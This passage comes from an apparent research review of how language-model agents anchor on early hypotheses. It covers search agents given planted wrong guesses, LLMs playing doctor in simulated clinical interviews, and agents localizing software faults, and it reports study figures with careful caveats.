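The other models fit this pattern less well. The instruction to read both sides made almost no difference to Qwen3-Next, though it should have helped, since that model had left visible documents unopened. GLM-5 gained 30 points with the instruction while opening hardly any more counter-evidence. It had lost only 21 points to the wrong guess, so the instruction must have done more than undo the guess's effect. The instruction may have made GLM-5 more decisive, since the model had refused to choose an author in about a fifth of trials, with or without the guess.

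The share of trials in which MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence rose by 7 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Xiao and Yu don't explain the drop. One possible reason is that both instructions can also send an agent back to the documents that support the wrong author, and MiniMax was already the model most likely to follow those documents. A developer who measured only how often the agent opened counter-evidence would have recorded an improvement. The number game had the same problem, because a remedy could raise success without changing the tests. Xiao and Yu call their trials exploratory, and they ran them on only six models.

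### Belief, deference or a repeated name

An agent may search for a planted name only because the user asked it to, and that alone might explain the GPT-5.6 results. With the wrong guess, the share of Luna's queries that contained the planted name rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of its searches that returned mostly documents supporting that candidate rose from 40% to 84%. Sol's figures rose from 15% to 68% and from 38% to 77%. But the search tool ranks documents by matching words. Three documents support Corvane and a page holds three results, so one query with her name can fill the page with them. An agent with no opinion would get the same page, and Xiao and Yu say they can't tell from their data whether an agent prefers the guess or is repeating its words.

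This means that the large losses for the GPT-5.6 models are good evidence that they searched narrowly, but weak evidence that a belief made them do so. The agents still should have searched more widely, since they had eight calls and a search for the work's title without any author's name would have been an obvious next step.

Deference to the user could also explain what happened after the search. Right guesses from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, and the gain was clear for seven of the nine models. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that following a correct belief may be proper updating, and a user's opinion is some evidence when the user might know something. An agent that gives the user's opinion too much weight gets the same faulty result as one that is attached to its own idea, but the remedy might be different.

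When the model opened by stating its own hypothesis, with no user involved, the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.5, and only the 9.5-point gain, for GLM-5, was clear. These results don't show that models readily give up their own guesses, because this opening hardly tests the effect of a model's own wrong but plausible guess. In a fictional world, a model has nothing to base a guess on and is unlikely to name either candidate. If it searched for some third name, it would find nothing that favours the wrong author.

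Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly came closer to such a test in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026). They used BrowseComp-Plus, a public set of 830 difficult questions and about 100,000 documents. For each question, they recorded a wrong answer that the model had given without searching, then put it back into the conversation as the assistant's own tentative guess. They tested two small open models on 100 of the questions. Qwen3.5 named the wrong answer in 10% of its final responses, up from 2% without the planted guess, and Nemotron 3 Nano did so in 21%, up from 3%.

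No user had expressed an opinion, so deference to a user can't be the explanation. When the guess came from a user instead, the two models adopted it more often (20.3% compared with 14.7%), but the user's message was also worded differently. With identical wording, the average difference disappeared, because Qwen3.5 adopted the user's guess more often and Nemotron adopted the assistant's more often, by 7 points each. A model could still go along with words that experimenters insert into the assistant's turn, as it goes along with a user.

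Stronger wording had a larger effect on some models. Pagadala and colleagues also ran a version without searching, in which the prompt already contained passages with the right answer. Nemotron answered 73.2% of these questions correctly with no guess in the prompt, 57.2% when the assistant had flatly stated the wrong answer, and 40.3% when a user was certain of it and asked for confirmation. When the user insisted in the same way, the accuracy of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. But gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user, so a fall in accuracy under pressure doesn't always mean that the model adopted the guess.

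The same study measured how the wrong guess affected the search itself, and its results differ from those of Xiao and Yu. Queries named the wrong candidate more often, by 9 points for Qwen3.5 and 2 for Nemotron. Yet the agents retrieved the pages containing the right answer at least as often with the wrong guess as without it (51% compared with 50% for Qwen3.5, and 31% compared with 25% for Nemotron). For Qwen3.5, the pages found with and without a wrong guess differed no more than the pages found in two runs without a guess.

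So wrong guesses don't always make retrieval collapse as it did for Luna and Sol. The BrowseComp-Plus experiment used different models, but the search was also different. Its agents had up to 20 rounds, five results at a time, and a tool that matches meaning as well as words. Under those conditions, a name in one query does less harm than it does in a world of two dozen documents.

Pagadala and colleagues also placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results. Nemotron opened a decisive source in 38% of runs without a wrong guess and 46% of runs with one. Qwen3.5 did so in 40% and 36%, respectively. Agents often leave the best document unopened even when nobody has suggested an answer, so an unopened page is not by itself evidence that a hypothesis influenced the search.

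### Guesses that come from the search

An agent may also get its first idea from the first document it reads. Xiao and Yu tested this by swapping the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right candidate and the other supporting the wrong one. The third result was neutral, and no user offered an opinion. The agents had only three calls, enough for one search and two documents.

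Putting the wrong candidate's document first made agents name that candidate more often. The effect was clear for nine of the ten models and ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The nine included the three models that a user's wrong guess had not harmed, with increases of 15 points for Sonnet 5, 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 26 for Opus 5. Evidently, a model that resists a user's wrong suggestion can still be misled by which document comes first in its search.

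Opus 5's errors seem to have come from stopping its search early. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right candidate in 58 of 200 trials and never named the wrong candidate in those trials. It named the wrong candidate in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right candidate's document in 181 trials and still named the wrong candidate in 66% of them.

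When the researchers put all the relevant documents into the prompt in full, order had no clear effect on nine of the ten models. Searching may make models more prone to anchoring, but an agent that can open only two documents also has less evidence than one that receives all five, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from that.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers gave agents a record of work that had led nowhere. For one question, the agent had to find which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The route to the answer goes through a delegation and its leader, while a second trail follows the organizing committee and never reaches the answer. Before the agent's first move, the researchers filled its history with ten searches along the second trail. For comparison, they began other runs with ten searches of about the same total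 length on neutral documents. They then measured whether the agent later switched to the productive route, counting a switch if at least one search returned mostly documents from that route.

Qwen3-Next switched in every trial with no history, in 87% with the neutral history and in 23.5% with the dead end. A long history therefore had some effect by itself, but its content mattered far more. Seven other models switched less often after the dead end than after the neutral history, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax showed no effect. These eight models still switched in more than 80% of trials. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that agents persist out of commitment to their own work.

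Agents may respond differently to a planted search history than to one they produced themselves. In an exploratory version, the agents did the unproductive work themselves, because the search tool favoured the dead end for the first five searches. Many trials ended before a sixth search. In the trials that continued, every model except Haiku 4.5 changed direction at least three-quarters of the time. Giving up or answering too soon may be a more common problem than persisting with a dead end.

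### How agents word their queries unprompted

Experiments with planted hypotheses show what can change an agent's search, but they don't measure how often the agent's own hypotheses direct its searches. Several other studies from 2026 measured queries in ordinary searches.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model tested, more than half the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

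These figures show that agents rely heavily on their own ideas, but not that those ideas lead to bad queries. A question about an unnamed person often can't be answered without trying out names. The study describes search as mainly a way of confirming internal guesses, and cites as evidence a second experiment that removed every document supporting the right answer. On average, agents then got at least one of four attempts right on 6.2% of questions, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. But the no-search prompt told models to make their best guess, while the search prompt asked them to cross-check sources, so some agents may have rightly withheld answers they couldn't support.

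Agents also fill gaps in the question with assumptions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as dates, places and technical terms from research questions and compared the queries of three agents. When the questions were vaguer, a larger share of the words in the queries did not come from the user, earlier queries or retrieved documents. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the missing details. Their reports still cited sources that supported their claims, but answered the intended question less well.

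Part of the increase in untraced words follows from the method. If an agent would have searched for "COVID-19" anyway, the word counts as the user's when the question contains it and as the agent's own when the researchers have deleted it. Wen and colleagues also found that agents moved between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less. Deleting words from the question can't explain these changes so simply.

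An agent's early reading also changes its later queries. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 108 pairs of searches with a public research agent. Both searches in a pair began with the same query over the same documents, but one ranked supporting evidence first and the other ranked opposing evidence first. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs, and the sequence of chosen documents differed in 75%. These percentages don't measure whether the later queries leaned towards the evidence the agent had read first.

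Agents may behave similarly in real use. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which analysed logs of more than 14 million search requests, found that agents tend to stay close to their earlier queries and seldom relax a constraint. This could reflect a fixed idea or just a habit of rewording. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of search problems about Korea, describes failures in which an agent settles on a candidate early, then runs searches that only confirm it and treats unresolved clues as satisfied.

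Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) published one such failure query by query in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*. The task was to find a school mentioned in a 2019 interview with an unnamed artist. The artist grew up in a town of about 114,000 people whose name took its present spelling around 1316. GPT-5.5 guessed that the town was Warrington and searched for artists from there. When that failed, it went back to the clue about the spelling and identified the town as Crawley. It then tried one wrong artist before finding the right one, Dani Sylvia.

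Claude Opus 4.7 saw the name Renato Paris in a title on its first page of results. Most of its later queries were about him: his biography, his training, a musician he might have worked with, and the Italian city of Forlì. Its searches for Forlì's population and the history of the city's name were proper tests, because they could have ruled the idea out. But it kept adding unsupported details to the same candidate when it should have returned to the original clues.

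Both models guessed wrong at first. Hsu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 tended to abandon a failed guess where Opus 4.7 pursued it, but they looked at cases that GPT-5.5 had won and don't report how often this happened. Opus 4.7 also averaged 6.8 searches per question, compared with GPT-5.5's 13.5, so some of its failures may have come from stopping sooner. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the newer Opus 5 did no worse when a user guessed wrong. It was still 26 points more likely to name the wrong candidate when that candidate's document came first, and Opus 4.7 also found Renato Paris on the first page of results.

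## Simulated clinical interviews

A patient's first complaint could steer an interview much as the first page of results steered these searches. Researchers study this with simulated consultations, in which a language model plays the doctor and another model or a person plays the patient.

### How a simulated consultation works

Researchers start with a written record of a patient's symptoms, history and test results, along with a known diagnosis. Whoever plays the patient answers from this record. The model playing the doctor is given only a few opening facts, such as the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It can then ask questions up to a limit, often 20, and give its diagnosis at any point. Graders can separately score the questions, when the model stopped asking them, and the diagnosis. Some studies use physicians as graders, while others use language models or match the diagnosis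 against a list.

Researchers can use this set-up to learn much about a hypothesis the doctor model never states. They know every fact the model could have obtained, so they can see which ones it never asked about. They can repeat the interview with the same patient but a different opening. They can also give the collected answers to a separate reader and ask which diagnosis those answers support.

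### One patient, two openings

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients who each had one to four conditions. A doctor who pursues only the condition behind the first complaint will miss the others. The prompt told the doctor models that a patient might have several diseases and that they shouldn't stop investigating after finding one. Even so, none of the six models named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews, on either of two collections of 800 patients.

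Poor questions can't be the whole reason, because the same models named the right set only 4% to 26% of the time even when they received the complete record.

To test the effect of the opening, the researchers simulated 195 patients who each had two equally severe diseases, and had the doctor interview each patient twice. One interview opened with the main complaint of the first disease and two findings that only that disease explained. The other did the same for the second disease.

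| Final diagnosis | GPT-5.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the disease in the opening | 65% | 58% |
| Includes the other disease | 32% | 41% |
| Only the disease in the opening | 47% | 33% |
| Only the other disease | 15% | 17% |
| Both | 17% | 24% |
| Neither | 21% | 26% |

Each disease took both roles, so the difference can't be due to one disease being easier to recognize. The opening clearly affected the diagnosis, but it also gave the doctor three findings for one disease before the interview began. A doctor who then asked even-handed questions would still finish with more evidence for that disease.

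A related experiment kept the main complaint and changed only the two findings after it. GPT-5.6 named the second disease in 37% of interviews when those findings fitted only the first disease, and in 51% when they fitted both. More than half of that increase came from interviews in which it named the second disease without the first. The share of interviews in which it named both rose from 27% to 32%, which could be due to chance.

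Kesmen and colleagues also tracked the evidence gathered in ordinary interviews, where four open models played the doctor and started from a single complaint. After each question, a fresh copy of the doctor model read the transcript and listed the diagnoses that the transcript supported. In 54 cases, the patient had another disease as severe as the one behind the complaint. The copy listed the complaint's disease more often than the other disease, by 8 percentage points at the start and 16 points when the doctor stopped. The complaint's disease first appeared on the list after a median of four questions, and the other disease after 11. In 46% of interviews, the other disease never appeared before the doctor stopped.

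Because the copy never saw the doctor's hypotheses, the researchers conclude that the doctor's questions followed the opening disease. That is plausible but not certain, since the copy did see the doctor's questions, which can reveal what the doctor suspects. The copy was also the same model, so it may have shared any tendency to give the first complaint too much weight. The 16-point figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2 to 29 points.

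### Separating the questions from the diagnosis

Another CLIMB experiment avoids most of these problems. It used seven respiratory diseases and 168 pairs of patients. The patients in each pair had the same opening, but one had a single disease and the other had a second disease as well. GPT-5.6 chose up to 20 questions from a menu of 49, and a program looked up each answer in the record.

For comparison, the researchers trained a decision tree on other patients. At each step, the tree selects the question that most reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. They also trained a statistical reader, which takes any set of answers and returns a list of likely diseases. By swapping different questioners and readers in and out, they could tell whether the questioner or the reader caused a failure. The table gives the share of patients whose diagnosis was exactly correct.

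| Who chose the questions | Who made the diagnosis | One disease | Two diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 | 36% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 | Statistical reader | 74% | 46% |
| Decision tree | GPT-5.6 | 47% | 23% |
| Decision tree | Statistical reader | 89% | 73% |
| Nobody (complete record) | GPT-5.6 | 42% | 26% |
| Nobody (complete record) | Statistical reader | 86% | 79% |

GPT-5.6 asked worse questions than the tree. When the same statistical reader made the diagnoses, accuracy was 15 points lower with GPT-5.6's questions for patients with one disease and 27 points lower for patients with two. Over the length of the tree's interviews, the tree gained 0.42 bits per question for patients with one disease and 0.53 for patients with two, compared with 0.27 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also made poor use of the answers. Even with the complete record, it correctly diagnosed only 26% of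 patients with two diseases, compared with 79% for the statistical reader.

GPT-5.6 also changed its questions less readily than the tree did when a second disease changed the answers. It asked both patients in a pair mostly the same first five questions. A model that had settled on one disease would behave this way, but so would one working through a standard list of questions about coughs and sore throats.

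Kesmen and colleagues call the pattern single-hypothesis tracking, and they show how even a careful questioner could fall into it. Suppose a doctor believes that the patient has exactly one of $n$ diseases, and gives the favourite a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, which is at least one half. By the doctor's own beliefs, the expected information gain of any question is at most

$$-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\log_2(n-1)$$

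With 49 candidate diseases and the most likely one at 99%, this limit is 0.14 bits. The doctor assumes the patient has only one disease, so it has almost no reason to ask anything else.

The researchers say that this is an idealized doctor, not an account of how a language model works. One resemblance was that diseases seemed to compete in GPT-5.6's diagnoses. From the tree's answers, it named a disease 81.0% of the time when the patient had only that disease, and 69.6% when the patient also had a second one. The statistical reader's rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.5%. GPT-5.6 still named two or more diseases for 76% of the patients who had two, but it often chose the wrong ones.

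### Selective attention and aimless questions

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into consultations and tested 15 models in the role of doctor. Accuracy fell by 13 to 39 percentage points when the models had to interview the patient instead of reading the record. Kimi K2.5, the most accurate model in interviews, diagnosed 42% of patients correctly, compared with 72% from the record.

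The paper describes four failed interviews in detail and presents one as a case of selective attention. The patient was a four-year-old boy with fever, a rash and an enlarged liver and spleen. The model stopped after 11 of its 20 turns and diagnosed acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, but the answer key listed acute myeloid leukaemia. According to the researchers, the model had focused on the evidence that confirmed an attractive diagnosis.

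The model was probably right. The boy's abnormal cells carried the markers CD19 and CD10 and lacked myeloperoxidase, which is the usual pattern in lymphoblastic leukaemia. The case also has little bearing on question choice, because the prompt gave the doctor the examination findings at the start.

In the other three interviews, the models' questions had too little direction. One patient was a confused 63-year-old smoker whose blood sodium was 110, far below the normal range of about 135 to 145. The doctor model had this result from the beginning, but it spent all 20 turns on general questions about his symptoms and habits and never gave a diagnosis. A working hypothesis about the low sodium would have improved that interview.

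Clinicians reviewed 100 failed dialogues and found anchoring, which they defined as fixating on an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence, in 49 of them. They found repetitive or empty turns in 57. They also reviewed 100 successful dialogues, but the paper doesn't give the number that contained anchoring, so we can't tell whether anchoring made failure more likely.

How a patient talks can also change the questions. In one example, a patient with heart failure and little education talks about eating too much salt, and the doctor model asks general questions and misses the diagnosis. When the same patient speaks like an educated person and mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asks about breathlessness when lying down and makes the correct diagnosis. Across the benchmark, accuracy differed by 7 or 8 points between the least and most educated patients. But a vague patient gives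 vague answers throughout the interview, so this is weaker evidence about first impressions than CLIMB's two openings.

### More questions and better questions

*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* tested 18 models using ten invented cases, with a neurosurgeon playing the patient and grading the interviews. In the eight cases that weren't emergencies, models that asked more questions tended to score higher on history-taking (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 models). Clear exceptions included Qwen3-Max, which used all 20 questions and scored 61.0%, and Kimi K2.6, which averaged 16.5 questions and scored 52.5%.

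Part of the correlation may come from the scoring, since a model that covers more topics has more chances to mention what the grader checks for. Stronger models might also ask more questions. In the emergency cases, models were supposed to end the interview early so that treatment could begin, so stopping early isn't always premature. The grader didn't record whether a model's questions all pointed towards one diagnosis, and each model had only one attempt at each case.

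MedRoundsQA measured how much of each patient's record the doctor's questions covered. Kimi K2.5 was the most accurate model in interviews but covered only 14% of the record. HuatuoGPT covered the most, at 37%, and was right 36% of the time. These coverage figures are not very reliable. A separate analysis of 300 cases, which counted only explicit questions, put HuatuoGPT's coverage at around 1% in every category.

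### When models commit

Researchers can study early commitment without letting the model ask questions. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, cut 1,035 written cases into pieces and showed 11 models the pieces one at a time. In one version, the models saw the diagnostic question and the answer options first. They had instructions to wait until they had enough information before answering, and they could change their answers later. In the other version, the models saw the question only after all the evidence.

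Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases before seeing any clinical information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.7% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 5.9%. In cases with nine turns, Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average, and GPT-5-mini at turn 3.7. The paper reports that more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, but this figure seems to describe only GPT-5-mini.

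The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% |

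GPT-5-mini's early answers were often wrong, but they did almost no lasting harm. It corrected about 85% of its early mistakes. It changed a wrong answer to the right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. The two medical models gave worse final answers than when the question came last, although they had seen the same evidence. MedGemma-1.5-4B barely improved on its first answers. An early answer can therefore persist in some models, while others revise it when the evidence changes.

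In this experiment, the model kept receiving evidence whatever it answered. A doctor who commits to a diagnosis during an interview stops asking questions, and may never hear the fact that would have changed it. Longer interviews didn't help in CLIMB, where GPT-5.6 questioned a simulated patient. The model stopped after a median of seven questions, and when Kesmen and colleagues made it continue to 20, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. More evidence helped GPT-5-mini when the case supplied it, but did not help GPT-5.6 when it had to choose its own questions. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that stopping later does little for a model that keeps asking poor questions.

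Fang and colleagues also argue that laboratory results lead models to answer. They moved the results to turn 2, 5 or 10 of ten-turn cases and recorded whether GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn. It did so in 75.0% of cases when the results came at turn 2, 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. For diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory results, the share at turn 2 was 88.0%.

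The fall from 75.0% to 8.3% exaggerates the effect. GPT-5-mini tends to answer early, so by turn 10 it had probably answered most cases already and could no longer give a first answer. It would be fairer to compare laboratory results with another kind of information when both arrive at turn 2. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, 25 of them with diseases that depend on laboratory results. Answering when a decisive result arrives is often reasonable, and the researchers found that early answers did more harm when the disease didn't depend on laboratory results.

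Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions to test whether models would still commit to an answer when allowed to abstain. The models chose an option on 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the questions. Instructing them to abstain unless highly confident lowered this range to 29–65%. These figures measure only willingness to abstain.

Another part of the study, closer to an interview, used 181 health questions that physicians had judged too vague to answer without more context, though not urgent. The five models answered 73% to 96% of them without asking for clarification, but the prompt had asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which may have discouraged questions. The models' ranking also changed with the task, so readiness to commit may not be a single trait. Opus 4.7 did worst on the questions with no correct option,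 but best on 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers.

### Other reasons for narrow questions

A doctor model that asks about only one disease may favour that disease, but it may also habitually keep interviews short or have run out of questions. CLIMB's menu experiment rules out the last two explanations for GPT-5.6, which used all 20 questions in 334 of 336 interviews, while the tree did better with ten or fewer on average. The length of an interview depends heavily on its format, so an early stop is poor evidence that a model has become sure of something. In free conversation, GPT-5.6 stopped after a median of seven questions. Four open models stopped after a median of 8 to 14 questions when the running count appeared in their general instructions, and after 17 to 20 when it appeared below each of the patient's answers.

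Misleading answers from the simulated patient could cause a model's errors. In a small check, CLIMB's patient model confirmed every symptom in the record but denied only 83% of those that weren't. The menu experiment avoids this problem because a program gives the answers, and the stroke benchmark avoids it because a neurosurgeon does, though one person's answers may vary. Mohamed and colleagues tried three patient models with the same doctor, and accuracy stayed between 29% and 31%. Three resident physicians who questioned the same kind of simulated patient diagnosed 48% of 60 hard cases, compared with 27% for five models. The patients therefore evidently gave useful answers when asked for them.

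Weak medical knowledge is harder to exclude as an explanation. Interviewing the same patient with two openings controls for it fairly well, because the model's knowledge of the two diseases is the same both times. The menu experiment doesn't control for it, because the tree learned from more than 10,000 records produced by the same software as the test patients. Those records showed which symptoms the software tends to combine, whereas GPT-5.6 had only its general knowledge of medicine. This difference could explain why the tree asked better questions, but it less clearly explains why the tree's advantage grew by 12 points when the patient had a second disease.

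In all of these designs, the model could be working from a standard list of questions, and some of the prompts encourage this. MedRoundsQA told the doctor to cover the onset, severity and timing of symptoms, then medications, allergies and habits. The stroke benchmark required a similar list. Kesmen and colleagues could test for this by giving the same patient two different openings in the menu experiment and comparing the questions. Questions guided by a hypothesis should change with the opening, while a general list would stay much the same. Their published comparison covers only patients who shared an opening. Even if the questions did change, the model might be using a separate list for each complaint.

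Kesmen and colleagues warn against inferring a model's internal state from any one of these patterns. The interview studies changed only what the model read, whereas in the preeclampsia case researchers changed the hypothesis inside the model. CLIMB also ran its doctor models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. In the number game, turning reasoning on changed how models tested their guesses and how often they succeeded, so CLIMB's results may not hold for models that reason before each question.

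All five studies used exam cases or invented patients. None measured the direction of a model's questions in real consultations or compared the questions with clinicians' logs. Mohamed and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Language models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These results suggest that much can go wrong when a model talks with a real person, but they don't show whether the models asked the wrong questions.

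## Records of agents looking for faults

An agent looking for a fault in software or in a simulated organism leaves a record, in order, of every file it opened, query it ran or experiment it chose, along with the results. Researchers usually know the true cause, because engineers later fixed the fault or the researchers created it themselves. They can therefore check whether the agent ever looked in the right place, what it already knew when it chose each step, and whether a result that contradicted its hypothesis changed what it did next.

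The record includes the agent's working hypothesis only where the agent wrote down some of its reasoning. The researchers also did not add or remove hypotheses to see how the search changed, so most of the evidence below is correlational. For example, agents that kept to one explanation often failed, but a difficult fault could cause both the persistence and the failure.

### Two meanings of anchoring

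Large online services often consist of dozens of small programs (microservices) that call one another. When one breaks, the first alarm may come from another several calls away. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the alerts from 300 faults in two such systems. In two of the three set-ups, the models also had tools for looking up components and the connections between them. Each model had to name three possible causes in order of likelihood.

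The researchers listed 16 reasoning failures from sample runs, and GPT-5 then looked for them in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its judgments. They told GPT-5 to mark anchoring when a model had the chance to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives before settling on a cause. Another sign was dropping a planned line of inquiry without good reason. The list separately includes failing to update a belief, which means keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts.

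Runs with either failure were at least 45% less likely to include the correct cause than runs without that failure. Anchoring was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models, but the paper gives its frequency only in a chart.

The rule counts alternatives but ignores whether the model needed any, so a model that named the cause immediately after a decisive alert could count as anchored. GPT-5 also had instructions not to mark a failure merely because the model's answer differed from the true cause, which implies that GPT-5 had access to the true cause. If that influenced its labels, the link between anchoring and wrong answers would look stronger than it is. The models were also weak by current standards. The best one ranked the right component and fault type first in 31% of cases on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one.

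In one part of the study, Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts about calls between services, and accuracy often went up. When those alerts were present, the models tended to focus on which service called which and overlook other links, such as which machine a service ran on. This suggests that prominent early information can narrow an inquiry. But the call alerts were also numerous and noisy, so removing them may have made the useful alerts easier to find.

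### Narrowing to one directory

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The agent gets the original bug report, any logs that came with it, and the code from before the fix. It has to name the blocks of code responsible. Three people independently labelled those blocks for every bug and then settled their differences. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts at each bug.

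GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 72.6% of the responsible blocks on average. Among bugs with no usable stack trace (a list of the functions running when the program crashed), it found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function and 65.6% when the report named none of the faulty code. Reports of the second kind give any investigator less information, so the difference doesn't measure bias.

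The clearest case of early narrowing is a bug in ZooKeeper, a system that helps groups of servers coordinate. After a restart, the servers disagree about their data. The bug report focuses on how the servers elect a leader, which is handled by code in a directory called "quorum". Agents often went to that directory early and stayed there. The main fault is one directory up, in the function that shuts a server down, which keeps old data in memory when it should discard it. No keyword search inside the quorum directory can find that function, but the directory has plenty of code that can be used to build a coherent but wrong explanation.

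Jiang and colleagues compare two attempts at this bug by the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Both began with searches about the retained database. In the first, the model went on to the code that synchronizes the servers and blamed it. In the second, it also searched for "clear" and "shutdown" and found the fault. The researchers describe the narrowing in the first attempt as common but don't count how often it happened.

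In 124 runs, the researchers automatically checked whether either of the first two source files the agent opened was one it finally blamed. In 26 runs (21%) neither was, and they call these late recoveries. Only nine of the 80 successful runs were late recoveries, and the researchers conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypotheses.

The same figures can be read differently, as a sign that a bad start is hard to recover from. The other 17 late recoveries must have been among the 44 unsuccessful runs, so agents had moved on from their first files in 39% of the runs that failed, a larger share than in the runs that succeeded. Most of the successful agents had opened a right file early and had no reason to leave it. Runs that ended on files they had not opened first succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest, though harder bugs may account for some of that gap.

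An agent's starting point is partly luck. GPT-5.4 tried each of 120 bugs three times, and for 29 of them it did not open the same source file first every time. In another ZooKeeper case, one model searched the same logs in two attempts. It first looked for messages about elections and followed them to the wrong code, but on the other attempt it looked for errors and found the fault. The report was the same both times, so the report alone can't have determined the direction of the search.

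Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents should keep the evidence for each hypothesis separate. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) describes a system that does something similar, modelled on how programmers debug. It writes a hypothesis about each suspicious piece of code and assigns a separate agent to test each of the more likely ones. On 591 bug reports, it scored 23% to 39% higher than earlier methods on a standard measure of how highly they rank the faulty code. The system also filters the code beforehand and follows calls from one function to another, so the gain can't be attributed to the rival hypotheses alone.

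### Unused evidence in 5,000 investigations

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how nine agent programs investigated 500 faults in a microservice test system. All nine used the model Qwen3.5-Plus, and one, ThinkDepth.ai, also ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, making ten combinations of model and program. The researchers traced each fault's route from the broken service to the one that raised the alarm, so that they could judge each step of an investigation against it. They analysed the steps only for the four programs that all query the data in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the purpose of 92,501 queries, and the researchers accepted 96% of the 1,000 labels they reviewed.

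In ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet named the right service in 90.0% of cases and Qwen in 79.2%. Sonnet's next query followed up at least some of the relevant services in the previous result 54.3% of the time, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. An agent can use a result without querying the same service again, so the follow-up rates probably understate how much evidence both models used.

Sonnet's queries also covered more kinds of things. Both models began by surveying errors and delays, but Qwen mostly kept searching logs and following calls, while Sonnet moved on to resources such as memory. Sonnet tested a named resource in 82.8% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Qwen. Sonnet was much more accurate than Qwen on resource faults (94% compared with 75%), but about equally accurate on faults in web requests (87% and 88%). This is consistent with narrow querying causing some of Qwen's failures, though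 the two models differ in many other ways.

Unsuccessful runs were longer than successful ones for both models, averaging 51 rounds of queries versus 43 for Qwen and 38 versus 31 for Sonnet, so stopping too early doesn't explain most of these failures.

Two of the researchers read all 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs and independently coded what had gone wrong, with Claude Opus 4.8 helping to retrieve evidence. They assigned identical codes to 144 of the runs. The table gives the more common codes and the share of failed runs with each, and a run can have several codes.

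| What went wrong | Sonnet 4.6 (50 runs) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Never checked the relevant resource by name | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Never compared the data with normal operation | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Blamed the most conspicuous anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
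| Misread what the data meant for a service, such as which side of a call was at fault | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Named as the cause a state that was not among the permitted options | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Lu and colleagues call the last of these "anchor lock". It is closer to Riddell and colleagues' "failure to update" than to their "anchoring", so the frequencies in the two studies aren't comparable. The anchor lock count may also understate how often an early idea did harm. An agent that is sure that one service is at fault has little reason to test the others, and if it never finds conflicting evidence, its run doesn't count as anchor lock. The omissions in the first three rows could come from such a fixed idea or from not knowing what to check.

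### A hidden fault in a simulated gene network

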